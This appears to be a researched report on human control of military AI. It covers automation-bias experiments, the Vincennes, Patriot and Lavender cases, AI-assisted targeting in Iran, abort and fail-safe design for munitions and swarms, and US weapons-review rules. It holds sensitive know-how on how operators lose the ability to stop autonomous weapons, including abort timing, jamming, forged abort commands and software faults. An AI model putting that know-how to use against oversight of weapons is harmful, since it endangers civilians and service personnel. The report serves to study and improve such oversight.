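For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a more realistic tool, a replica of a targeting system, and used it in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap. Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of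 Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that the researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It is weaker evidence that they exercise control well, because soldiers who approve fewer strikes may still reject the wrong ones. People who know they are being studied may also take more care than they would near the end of a long shift.

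A smaller Australian experiment did measure whether decisions were correct. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, showed film clips to 54 officer cadets in August 2024 and, after blurring the footage, to another 27 that September. Each cadet had to decide whether to shoot a person who appeared in the clip. Some clips carried a correct label of the kind that image-recognition software produces, others a wrong label or none. These are the shares of correct decisions when the person carried either a rifle or an oddly shaped camera:

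| Label on the screen | Clearer footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. The object the person carried mattered far more. In the clearer footage, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell from 94% to 32% when a wrongly labelled man in military clothing held a camera instead of a rifle. Correct labels did little to prevent these mistakes, and cadets were usually confident even when wrong.

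The blurred clips produced only 162 decisions across the three kinds of label, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points. Researchers had also briefed the cadets on the limits of AI target recognition. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit their conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes, and an officer reviewing a target assembled from phone records and old imagery has much less to see.

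*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reported two experiments in 2024 on how people respond to unreliable AI advice about lethal force, and warned that overtrust could lead to deaths. Participants in newer military samples seem to defer less to AI, but the tasks differ too much to show that soldiers have improved or that they generally do better than civilians.

Surveys of attitudes can't show whether operators exercise the control they are given. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. Some human control and international oversight both increased their trust. The survey measured what officers said about hypothetical systems, so it can't show whether they would catch an error in a real one.

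The aircraft experiments may also underestimate automation bias because participants decided before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models rely on other software, reviews earlier research on people and reports that deciding first reduces over-reliance. An officer using a targeting program normally starts the review from the program's recommendation.

No published experiment seems to have tested how officers respond to advice from a language model. The nearest studies test the models themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found a significant risk that models in simulated conflicts would suggest strikes that violate IHL, with estimates of civilian harm rising as the simulations went on. The choice of model was the main predictor of that risk. Fluent text could make it harder for an officer to reject such suggestions. *Trusting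 the Tool* cites research in which people who received fluent help from a language model felt they understood a subject well but learned the least.

### The Vincennes and the Patriot losses

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew had the Aegis combat system, which combines radar data and helps direct the ship's weapons. They mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat.

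The U.S. Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the ship's recorded data. The data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a military code. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because the operator had left the device that reads such codes pointed at the airport. The investigation concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

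Kahn and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. This somewhat overstates what Aegis did, because it recorded the right altitude and code but people supplied the identification. The large displays also made the mistake easier because they did not show altitude, and the Pentagon's review recommended looking at ways to add it. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, pointed out that American warships in the area could not monitor civilian air traffic control frequencies apart from the distress channel. The crew therefore lacked an easy independent check.

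In two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, people accepted a Patriot air-defence system's wrong identification of an aircraft. On 23 March an American Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence and killed both airmen. On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot.

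The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that several factors contributed to the Tornado's loss. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad, the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had no working link to its headquarters, which could have given it a wider picture. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on generic threats and had not prepared them well to recognise false alarms.

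The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With some 60 Patriot units deployed, even a very rare misidentification was likely to happen eventually. The board recommended more operator oversight and control. Horowitz and Kahn similarly attribute the losses partly to organisational practice that favoured the automated settings.

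*Intermediate Judgments and Trust in Artificial Intelligence-Supported Decision-Making* groups the Vincennes and Patriot cases as examples of people misconstruing information from automated systems. But the Vincennes crew needed to pay more attention to the recorded data, whereas the Patriot crews needed better grounds for doubting a label. In both cases, having people present with formal authority over the weapon did not ensure that they used the right information.

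### The Lavender allegations

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation into Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to Responsible Statecraft, Lavender reportedly gave every Gazan a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a Hamas militant. Another program reportedly alerted soldiers when a marked person returned home. CIGI's *AI at War* summarises the central claims: Lavender identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds, and the system had an error rate of about 10%.

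If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The investigation relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said they mainly used the 20 seconds to confirm that the target was a man. This check would catch few of the mistakes that matter, such as mistaking a male relative who used a militant's phone for the militant himself.

The Israeli military denied the account, telling The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, also maintains that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force. That principle does not specify how carefully the commander must decide,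 so it does not rule out a 20-second review.

Later reporting has shifted attention to the rules that commanders set. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, say it is "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide, as was claimed early on. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. A report carried by NZ Herald says software also used drone footage and mobile-phone signals to estimate how many civilians a strike might harm. A former legal adviser quoted in the report says the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant in 2014. The rights group Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, said it accepted about 15 for a low-level militant in the Gaza war.

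The 20-second figure remains disputed, and no public logs show how long officers spent on each target or how many they rejected. The reports on accepted civilian deaths also show that review time can't be the only measure of control. An officer might spend an hour confirming a target's identity and then approve a strike under a rule that permits 15 civilian deaths.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

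American officials have confirmed that AI had a major role in the war that began on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led U.S. Central Command, wrote that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, and that AI could cut processes from hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Cooper's statement and describes an earlier demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003.

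The official statements establish that AI influenced targeting and that policy left the final decision to people. They do not specify how long reviewers had, what they could see or how often they rejected a recommendation.

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and 13,000 in the first month, according to O'Connor's press account, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The first day's total works out to about one target every 86 seconds. This average doesn't show how long each review took, because many teams worked in parallel and planners had probably prepared some targets before the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed but that the people behind it might be unable to keep up.

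Maven reportedly includes a language model supplied by Anthropic. Its chief executive told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the military had used Anthropic's software to select targets in Iran, according to Amnesty International USA.

Accounts of the Minab school strike have changed as more information has come out. In March, The Washington Post (2026) reported that an intelligence error on the target list was the likely cause. In Air Force Times coverage, former officials and an outside drone maker blamed old data and human mistakes, not AI.

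A later account gives AI a larger role. In September Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed to the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline makes AI sound like the main cause. Bloomberg's account is compatible with much of the earlier reporting, because staff can rely too much on software that correctly processes bad data.

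The Pentagon has not published its findings, and The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that it had also delayed a separate intelligence review. The claim of overreliance on AI at Minab therefore comes from a serious press report based on officials' accounts and has not been established.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some evidence suggests that training helps people reject wrong advice. West Point cadets, who receive instruction in both military decisions and AI, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, and they were better at the task before they received any advice, averaging 77% in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the public. The cadets still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for this gap, but the researchers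 could not separate the effect of training from that of selection.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little background in AI followed the advice they were given more than those with almost none. If the same pattern holds for officers, a short introduction to AI might even do harm. The British inquiry's criticism of Patriot training suggests a more specific approach, in which crews practise on the kind of false alarms their own system produces.

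Making the user decide first, a technique known as cognitive forcing, has better experimental support, though mostly outside the military. A targeting interface could show the officer the images and intelligence without the program's label or score, and reveal the recommendation only after the officer has identified the building. The officer would still know that the program had flagged the building, so the judgement would not be completely independent. The procedure also takes time, and it can't help if everything on the screen is out of date.

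*Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance on software, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. An officer can easily check a dated photograph that shows a playground, but a paragraph about suspicious patterns of movement may persuade them without giving them anything to verify. This qualifies the result of the Israeli experiment, in which more information made people as willing to rely on the software as on human analysts. That change is an improvement only if the software is reliable enough to justify it.

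There is less direct evidence on displaying uncertainty. Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched public sample. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to the description, but the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

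A confidence score can mislead in the same way. In the invented airfield case, the munition scored the civilian weather radar at 0.91. An officer who saw that number might have felt more certain about a mistake. A score of 0.9 is useful only if about nine in ten objects with that score are labeled correctly under the conditions of actual use.

There is almost no direct evidence on workload limits. No published experiment appears to have varied how many AI-generated targets officers must review in an hour and measured the mistakes they let through. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a civilian experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. Shortening the review to 12 seconds, as in the earlier calculation for 600 nominations an hour, would probably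 leave more wrong suggestions uncorrected. But the experiment can't show whether officers need one minute or ten to review each target.

More reliable software can also make people less watchful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. Analysts get little practice at this if the recommendations are nearly always right.

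### Compared with people working alone

People working without AI also make terrible mistakes. In August 2021, American analysts watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, decided that its driver was preparing a bomb attack, and directed a drone strike that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Air Force's investigation attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication. In the Australian experiment, cadets who saw no label made the wrong decision in 22% of the clearer camera-and-rifle clips and 33% of the blurred ones.

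Defenders of military AI can reasonably object to comparing it with a perfect human. Shereshevsky accepts that it might help soldiers distinguish lawful from unlawful targets. A program could detect that a building has become a school or warn that a planned blast would reach a clinic, and it would not get tired.

A better program could also reduce mistakes while people exercise less control. Suppose about 10% of one program's recommendations are wrong and officers catch half of those errors, so 5% of all recommendations are wrong and get through. A better program is wrong only 2% of the time, but the officers have grown complacent and catch one error in ten, so 1.8% get through. Someone who wants human control to prevent mistakes should prefer the second arrangement, but someone who thinks people should deliberate before they kill may not.

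Civilian deaths could rise even if the error rate falls. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that identifies 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and the effort needed to find targets has always limited how many a force could attack. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest compensating with stricter proportionality rules for AI-assisted strikes, such as presuming a strike illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. Shereshevsky acknowledges that this could encourage defenders to hide among civilians. It is also unclear whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause much less destruction without the software.

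Evidence from real campaigns does not yet support the claim that AI reduces harm. Shabibi analysed the early use of Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased after its introduction, with no evidence that the software had made targeting more accurate. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have raised the number of deaths on its own.

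To settle the question for a particular system, researchers would need to compare officers alone, officers using the software, and the software alone on the same cases. Armed forces could do this without firing a weapon by using past targets whose true identity later became clear and showing participants only what staff knew at the time. The cases should include schools in old databases, decoys, and correct recommendations that look suspicious. Researchers should randomly assign the order of advice and the number of cases per hour, run sessions as long as real shifts, and count lawful targets missed as well as civilians wrongly approved.

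Researchers would also need records from actual strikes to supplement such trials. For every nomination, including those that officers rejected, the records would have to show its source, the review time, the decision, the expected civilian harm and the result of an independent investigation afterwards. If unaided strikes harmed civilians 10% of the time and aided ones 7%, researchers would need about 1,350 strikes of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The Iran campaign was easily large enough to supply the aided strikes. Comparable unaided strikes would be harder to find, because commanders may use the software for different targets, in different places or under looser rules.

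## Stopping and correcting a system in use

People sometimes recognise a mistake only after an attack has begun. A crew that sees its munition turn towards the wrong radar has seconds to stop it. If nobody notices until rescuers reach the airfield, it is too late to save the two technicians, but the force can still prevent the same fault from killing others. Correction therefore has a fast loop during an attack and a slow loop from an incident to a repaired weapon, and the slow loop can take months or years.

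### Eight seconds and 400 metres

Suppose this time that the crew of the radar-hunting munition has a radio link and an abort button. When the munition begins its final dive, the crew takes 2 seconds to notice a problem, 5 to decide and 1 to transmit the command. At 50 metres per second, the munition flies 400 metres in those 8 seconds. It needs perhaps one more second to pull up or disarm, so the abort works only if the dive starts at least this far from the target:

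distance = speed × (detect + decide + transmit + take effect) = 50 × (2 + 5 + 1 + 1) = 450 metres

A munition that commits to its dive 300 metres out hits the radar after 6 seconds, 2 seconds before the command arrives. The crew had the authority to abort and a button that worked, but no practical power to change the result. If the munition speeds up as it dives, even less time remains:

| Distance at which the dive starts | Time left to decide at 50 m/s | Time left to decide at 100 m/s |
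|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2 seconds | None |
| 450 m | 5 seconds | Half a second |
| 1,000 m | 16 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 1,600 m | 28 seconds | 12 seconds |

Designers should plan for slow crews as well as average ones. If one crew in ten needs 15 seconds to decide, the minimum distance for that crew is 950 metres at the lower speed. A longer dive gives people more time, but the munition must then recognise its target from further away, and the enemy has longer to shoot it down.

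Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) has said, in a statement quoted by Janes, that its Mini Harpy munition gives operators control "up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". With the delays assumed here, an abort command sent in the last 100 metres would not stop the attack, although the operator may well be able to send one.

The calculation also holds only if the crew can see some sign of the mistake. In the airfield case, the screen would have shown an air-defence radar with a score of 0.91, which looks like a correct identification. An abort works only if every step does. If crews notice 80% of mistakes, decide in time in 70% of those cases and have a working link in 90% of the cases where they decide in time, they stop about half of the wrongful attacks.

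Real crews can take much longer than 8 seconds. In December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two U.S. Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, about a minute apart. It shot down the first, whose two airmen ejected and survived. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. In that time the radar-hunting munition would fly nearly 15 km.

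It is unclear whether any command saved the second jet, so the episode is poor evidence that a late abort works. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile deactivated before impact. In the aircrew's account in Marine Corps Times, the missile's motor burned out before it passed one or two plane lengths behind them and exploded in the water.

### Designs that don't wait for the crew

Engineers can add mechanisms that stop a weapon without a timely human decision. They can also combine them, since each covers different failures.

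| Design | What sets it off | Where it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator abort | A command from the crew | A ceasefire, or an airfield that staff have just noticed | Slow crew, jammed link, forged command |
| Stop on lost link | Silence for a set time | Nobody can supervise the munition | A jammer defeats the attack |
| Expiry | A clock or a map boundary | No link at all | It does nothing until the munition reaches the limit |
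| Self-neutralisation | Any of the triggers above | Removes the blast | The airframe still falls, and the enemy may recover it |
| Return to a safe state | A fault or a lost link | Keeps the weapon and allows a second decision | The state may be dangerous in that place |

IAI sells weapons with and without an abort function. Its brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a radar-hunting weapon as "fully autonomous" and fire-and-forget, and lists no way to call it back. *HAROP* (2025) describes a related munition that a remote operator supervises and can abort. The Mini Harpy offers either operator control or full autonomy, according to IAI's product page, so whether people can stop it depends on its settings.

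A munition that stops when it loses its link needs a set waiting time. Suppose the link drops out by chance an average of twice per ten-minute flight, and the dropouts last 5 seconds on average, with many short ones and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If the munition stops after 2 seconds without a link, about 74% of flights will end needlessly. Waiting 10 seconds cuts this to 24%, and waiting 20 seconds to about 4%, but the munition then flies a kilometre without supervision each time it waits the full 20 seconds. Sustained jamming will still stop the munition at any setting. A force might accept that weakness over a city, where a wrongful attack would be worst, and rely on expiry alone when over open sea.

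Losing the communications link can also restrict a weapon without stopping it. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost contact, but they could still attack targets an operator had already selected. This rule preserved the operator's decision, although the facts behind it may have changed.

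An enemy could also forge an abort command. The usual defence is a message authentication code, a short string that only someone with a secret key can compute. The message also needs a counter, or the enemy could record a genuine abort and replay it against the next munition. These checks add little delay, but if the crew loads the wrong key, the munition will reject genuine commands too.

A person can also stop a system by mistake. CSIS's *Sailor Error Responsible for Failed Intercept Test* (2017) reports that in a U.S. missile-defence test in June 2017, a sailor wrongly marked the incoming target as friendly, which caused the SM-3 interceptor to destroy itself. In a war, the same mistake could let a real missile through. Requiring a second person to confirm each stop would prevent some of these errors, but it would lengthen the 5 seconds allowed for a decision. Two-person confirmation makes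 more sense for an interceptor defending a ship than for a munition diving towards an airfield.

Protecting a weapon's technology can also conflict with stopping the weapon safely. Directive 3000.09 calls for anti-tamper mechanisms, which make it harder for an enemy to study or alter a captured weapon. A self-destruct charge destroys the sensitive technology but scatters fragments. Disarming the warhead avoids the explosion, but it leaves the enemy a largely intact munition, and the falling airframe can still injure people below. The Mini Harpy, which weighs 50 kg according to IAI, has about as much kinetic energy at 50 metres per second as a one-tonne car at 40 km/h.

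### When the safe state isn't safe

Drones often have instructions to fly home if they lose contact with their operators, but this fail-safe relies on software that can itself fail. On 2 August 2010, operators in Maryland lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned U.S. Navy helicopter. Instead of returning to base, it flew about 20 nautical miles the wrong way, into restricted airspace near Washington, because of a software fault, according to FlightGlobal (2010). The operator regained control by switching to another ground station.

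Stopping can be dangerous even if the fail-safe works as written. A motionless boat, for example, can be hit by another that doesn't detect it. During a U.S. Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025, the boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them ashore, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*. Two months later, a drone boat stalled during another test and a second one crashed into it, Reuters reported.

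In June 2025 a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a Californian harbour with the drone's autonomous mode switched off. Someone on the dock accidentally sent a command that released the safety lock. The journalist Katrina Manson describes what followed in a book extract, Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). To prevent collisions, the drone's software tried to keep it 80 metres from every other object, but it was still tethered to the towboat. It sped off and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water. The captain had no means of stopping the drone.

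Operators sometimes have time to bring a malfunctioning aircraft down safely. When another Fire Scout could not lock on to the landing system of the frigate USS Simpson, operators tried several approaches and then ditched it at a safe distance. The crew recovered it that night, according to *Navy investigates unmanned helicopter mishaps*, a notice from NAVAIR, the Navy's aviation command. The operators had open water, a working link and no enemy nearby, but a crew fighting over a port might have none of these.

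### Swarms and lists

Stopping 20 munitions is harder than stopping one, because every munition has to receive the command. If each has an independent 95% chance of receiving a single broadcast, all 20 will receive it only 36% of the time. Sending the command three times raises the chance that all 20 receive it to over 99%, but a jammer could block all three broadcasts. If the munitions relay the command to one another and each relay takes a second, a munition four relays away, flying at 50 metres per second, travels another 200 metres before it gets the command.

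The command must also specify what to cancel. Suppose the crew recalls one munition because it has mistaken a weather radar for a military one. If the swarm reassigns unfinished tasks automatically, another munition may take over the attack. Cancelling all attacks on the radar would prevent this, as long as every munition recognises it as the same target. Cancelling the whole mission is safer, but it also stops the lawful attacks. A crew that spent 5 seconds on each of 20 munitions would need 100 seconds, so in practice most of its commands will have to apply to groups of munitions.

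Switching off a decision-support system stops only new recommendations. A program might send out 90 target nominations at 09:00, and staff might discover at 09:40 that it used an outdated database. By then, 55 of the targets might still be under review, 25 sent to units for planning, 7 with aircraft on the way, and 3 already struck. The list would also remain in slides, printed folders and other programs that had copied its labels.

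Staff therefore need to recall the nominations as well as stop the program. They have to know which nominations depended on the faulty source and who received each one. They should call the seven aircraft first, because those crews have the least time, and then suspend the other attacks until someone has checked the targets against a different source. Nominations could also expire after a set period, such as 24 hours, unless an officer confirms them with current information. This would work roughly like a self-destruct timer on a munition, but it would not affect printed copies.

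### From an incident to a proven repair

The Fire Scout case shows how a system already in use can be corrected over a period of weeks. The Navy restricted the helicopter's flights, traced the wrong turn to its software and developed a modification. It expected to resume flying in early September 2010, but FlightGlobal later reported that the Fire Scout returned to flight on 10 October, 69 days after the incident, with new software and procedures. Conditions were unusually favourable, because the failure was obvious, no enemy had caused the failure and the aircraft came back intact.

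Many failures are harder to notice. Suppose a munition makes a wrongful attack on one flight in 200 and the force properly investigates a tenth of its strike sites. On average, it will fly 2,000 times before investigators find the first wrongful attack. At 500 flights a year, that takes four years. A munition that dives on a weather radar but misses may never appear in a report. Monitoring has to include such near misses, because otherwise several people may die before the force learns of a fault.

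The slow loop can also fail at the reporting stage, when crews know about a fault but the information doesn't reach anyone who can act on it. Before the Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18, two of the ship's aids for recognising friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks: the Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) system, which picks up coded replies from aircraft, and the Link 16 data network. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that crew members did not properly pass these problems up the chain of command. The sailors on duty that night did not know that the IFF system wasn't working.

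After the incident, the Navy found that the IFF software problem affected other ships. It says it has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes also carried, and has started 15 training initiatives. Public evidence that these efforts worked is incomplete. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that in fiscal 2025, testers on another cruiser still found stability concerns in the Aegis display and radar software, though these may be unrelated to the IFF fault.

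After a failure is reported, missing records can lead engineers to make the wrong repair. Without the airfield munition's operating log, they may retrain the classifier when jamming caused the failure. The retrained model would pass its tests, but jamming would still send the next munition off course.

The drone boat accident of June 2025 raises a similar problem. The Navy told DefenseScoop that an inadvertent command had turned the engine on, and it held an immediate safety stand-down. Engineers later added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. *Incident 1561*, the AI Incident Database's public record of the accident, also mentions reported communication breakdowns between the boat's onboard systems and the separate autonomy software. The button is a sensible repair for a mistaken command, but it fixes only part of the fault if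 these breakdowns contributed.

While engineers look for a cause, commanders can withdraw the weapon, restrict its use or roll back the software. Rolling back is quick, but it helps only if the older version lacks the fault. In the airfield case, model 4.1 may not have been trained on that make of weather radar either. A ban on launches near civilian radars would be a better temporary measure, if staff know where those radars are. Commanders can also suspend a supplier. Reuters reported that the Pentagon's innovation unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris, whose autonomy software ran the boat in the June accident.

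The engineers then add recordings of the missed radar and retrain the model. Suppose the old model attacked that radar in 30% of encounters and the new one makes no mistake in ten tests. The old model would do that well less than 3% of the time, so the retraining has almost certainly helped. But the ten tests are still compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. Showing that the model is good enough takes far more tests than showing that it has improved. The new version must also pass the regression tests.

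Manufacturers' reports of quick repairs often leave this evidence out. According to Chomsky, in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Anduril says it found and fixed the software fault that led to boats being towed before testing resumed. It also says that one of its Altius drones flew successfully two days after engineers fixed a fault in its launch tube. Knowing the cause makes a repair more credible, but by the rule for failure-free trials, one successful flight is compatible with a failure rate of 95%. Frequent testing is still a good way to find faults before a war, as Anduril argues, and it worked at least in part with the towed boats, when four sailors warned in a report of "extreme risk to force" unless someone corrected and vetted the software configuration immediately.

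A proven repair must still be installed in every weapon. If a force has 1,000 munitions in sealed canisters and technicians can update 50 per working day, the old and new versions will both be in use for four weeks. A commander choosing a munition for use near an airfield needs to know which version it carries.

Suppliers may also need permission to send the repair, because the White House memorandum bans companies from making unapproved changes. The ban is sensible because an unannounced update could change how a weapon behaves in the middle of an operation and make its test results obsolete. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault would have to wait for an official to approve the repair. Approving an older, tested version in advance as a fallback would reduce the delay without letting the company change the system at will.

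The last step is to decide whether the repaired weapon needs a new review. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to test changes they make after the first operational tests. It requires a new review by senior officials only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval. A retrained classifier might keep the same design, mission and list of radars even though almost all its parameters have changed. The directive doesn't specify whether that is a substantial difference, and a project team that wants its weapon back in service has an incentive to decide that it isn't.

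## Who applies the requirements: reviews, waivers and contracts

A project team that wants its weapon in service is a poor judge of whether the weapon is ready. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three senior officials outside the team to approve most new autonomous weapons twice. The radar-hunting munition needs both approvals because it counts as an autonomous weapon.

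### Two approvals for an American munition

The first approval comes before formal development, when the department commits to building the weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the second most senior American officer) must all agree. The second approval comes before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of federal employees and serving officers advises them. The office that oversees operational tests belongs to the group but doesn't sign the approval.

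The officials have to verify these points:

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations of the controls, doctrine and training show that people can exercise it |
| Limits | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
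| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone monitors for changes in data, surroundings and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed performance, and engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

The first review deals mostly with plans, while the second requires evidence. In the invented airfield case, officials at the second review could have asked which civilian radars the testers had tried. Under the directive, they don't have to ask, and there is no error rate above which they must refuse. Oddly, the explicit check on risks to non-targets comes only at the first review, when there is no finished weapon to test, though the tests at the second review must still reflect the possible consequences of an unintended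 attack.

Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, explained to Breaking Defense (2023) that the procedure doesn't cover laboratory work or early prototypes. But under the directive, a prototype counts as fielded once troops put it to operational use, so a force can't avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental.

Small differences in design or purpose determine whether a system needs the senior review:

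| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that picks a radar inside a mapped box | Yes | It selects its own target |
| Same munition, limited to a radar the crew has selected | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Munition with both settings | Yes | One intended mode is autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at its own crewed ship | No | Local defence against objects |
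| Supervised gun that selects people approaching a base | Yes | The defence exemption covers only objects |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | No | The directive covers only weapon systems |

Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Under the directive, acquisition rules must also require a record of why each weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding.

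Much therefore depends on how a team classifies its weapon. Just Security warns that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, and a weapon classed as "semi-autonomous" doesn't need three signatures. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2019, when the policy was seven years old, a Pentagon spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. The Pentagon may have had no weapon that needed the review, or teams may have kept their designs within the exemptions, which would be a useful effect of the rule.

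Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It is aware of no report to the contrary, but also of no official statement that directly addresses the question. The directive does not prohibit such weapons if the officials approve them.

### Waivers, and what is in force

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the two senior approvals and their checklists, but the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. A force could therefore field the weapon quickly, but the people checking it would be closer to the project.

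Congress now requires the defence secretary to report each waiver to its defence committees within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The notice must describe the weapon, explain the reason for the waiver and state how long it should last. This discourages careless waivers, but legislators may learn of a waiver only after the weapon is in use.

As of December 2026, the published rules are still those of January 2023. The White House order to revise them also announced a classified annex, so outsiders can't be sure they know the whole policy.

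The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 left the directive in place but made it easier to bypass. It listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove, and it created a board that can waive requirements set by policy rather than statute. The senior review is one such requirement. No public evidence shows that the board has waived a review, and a waiver under the directive still needs the deputy secretary's approval.

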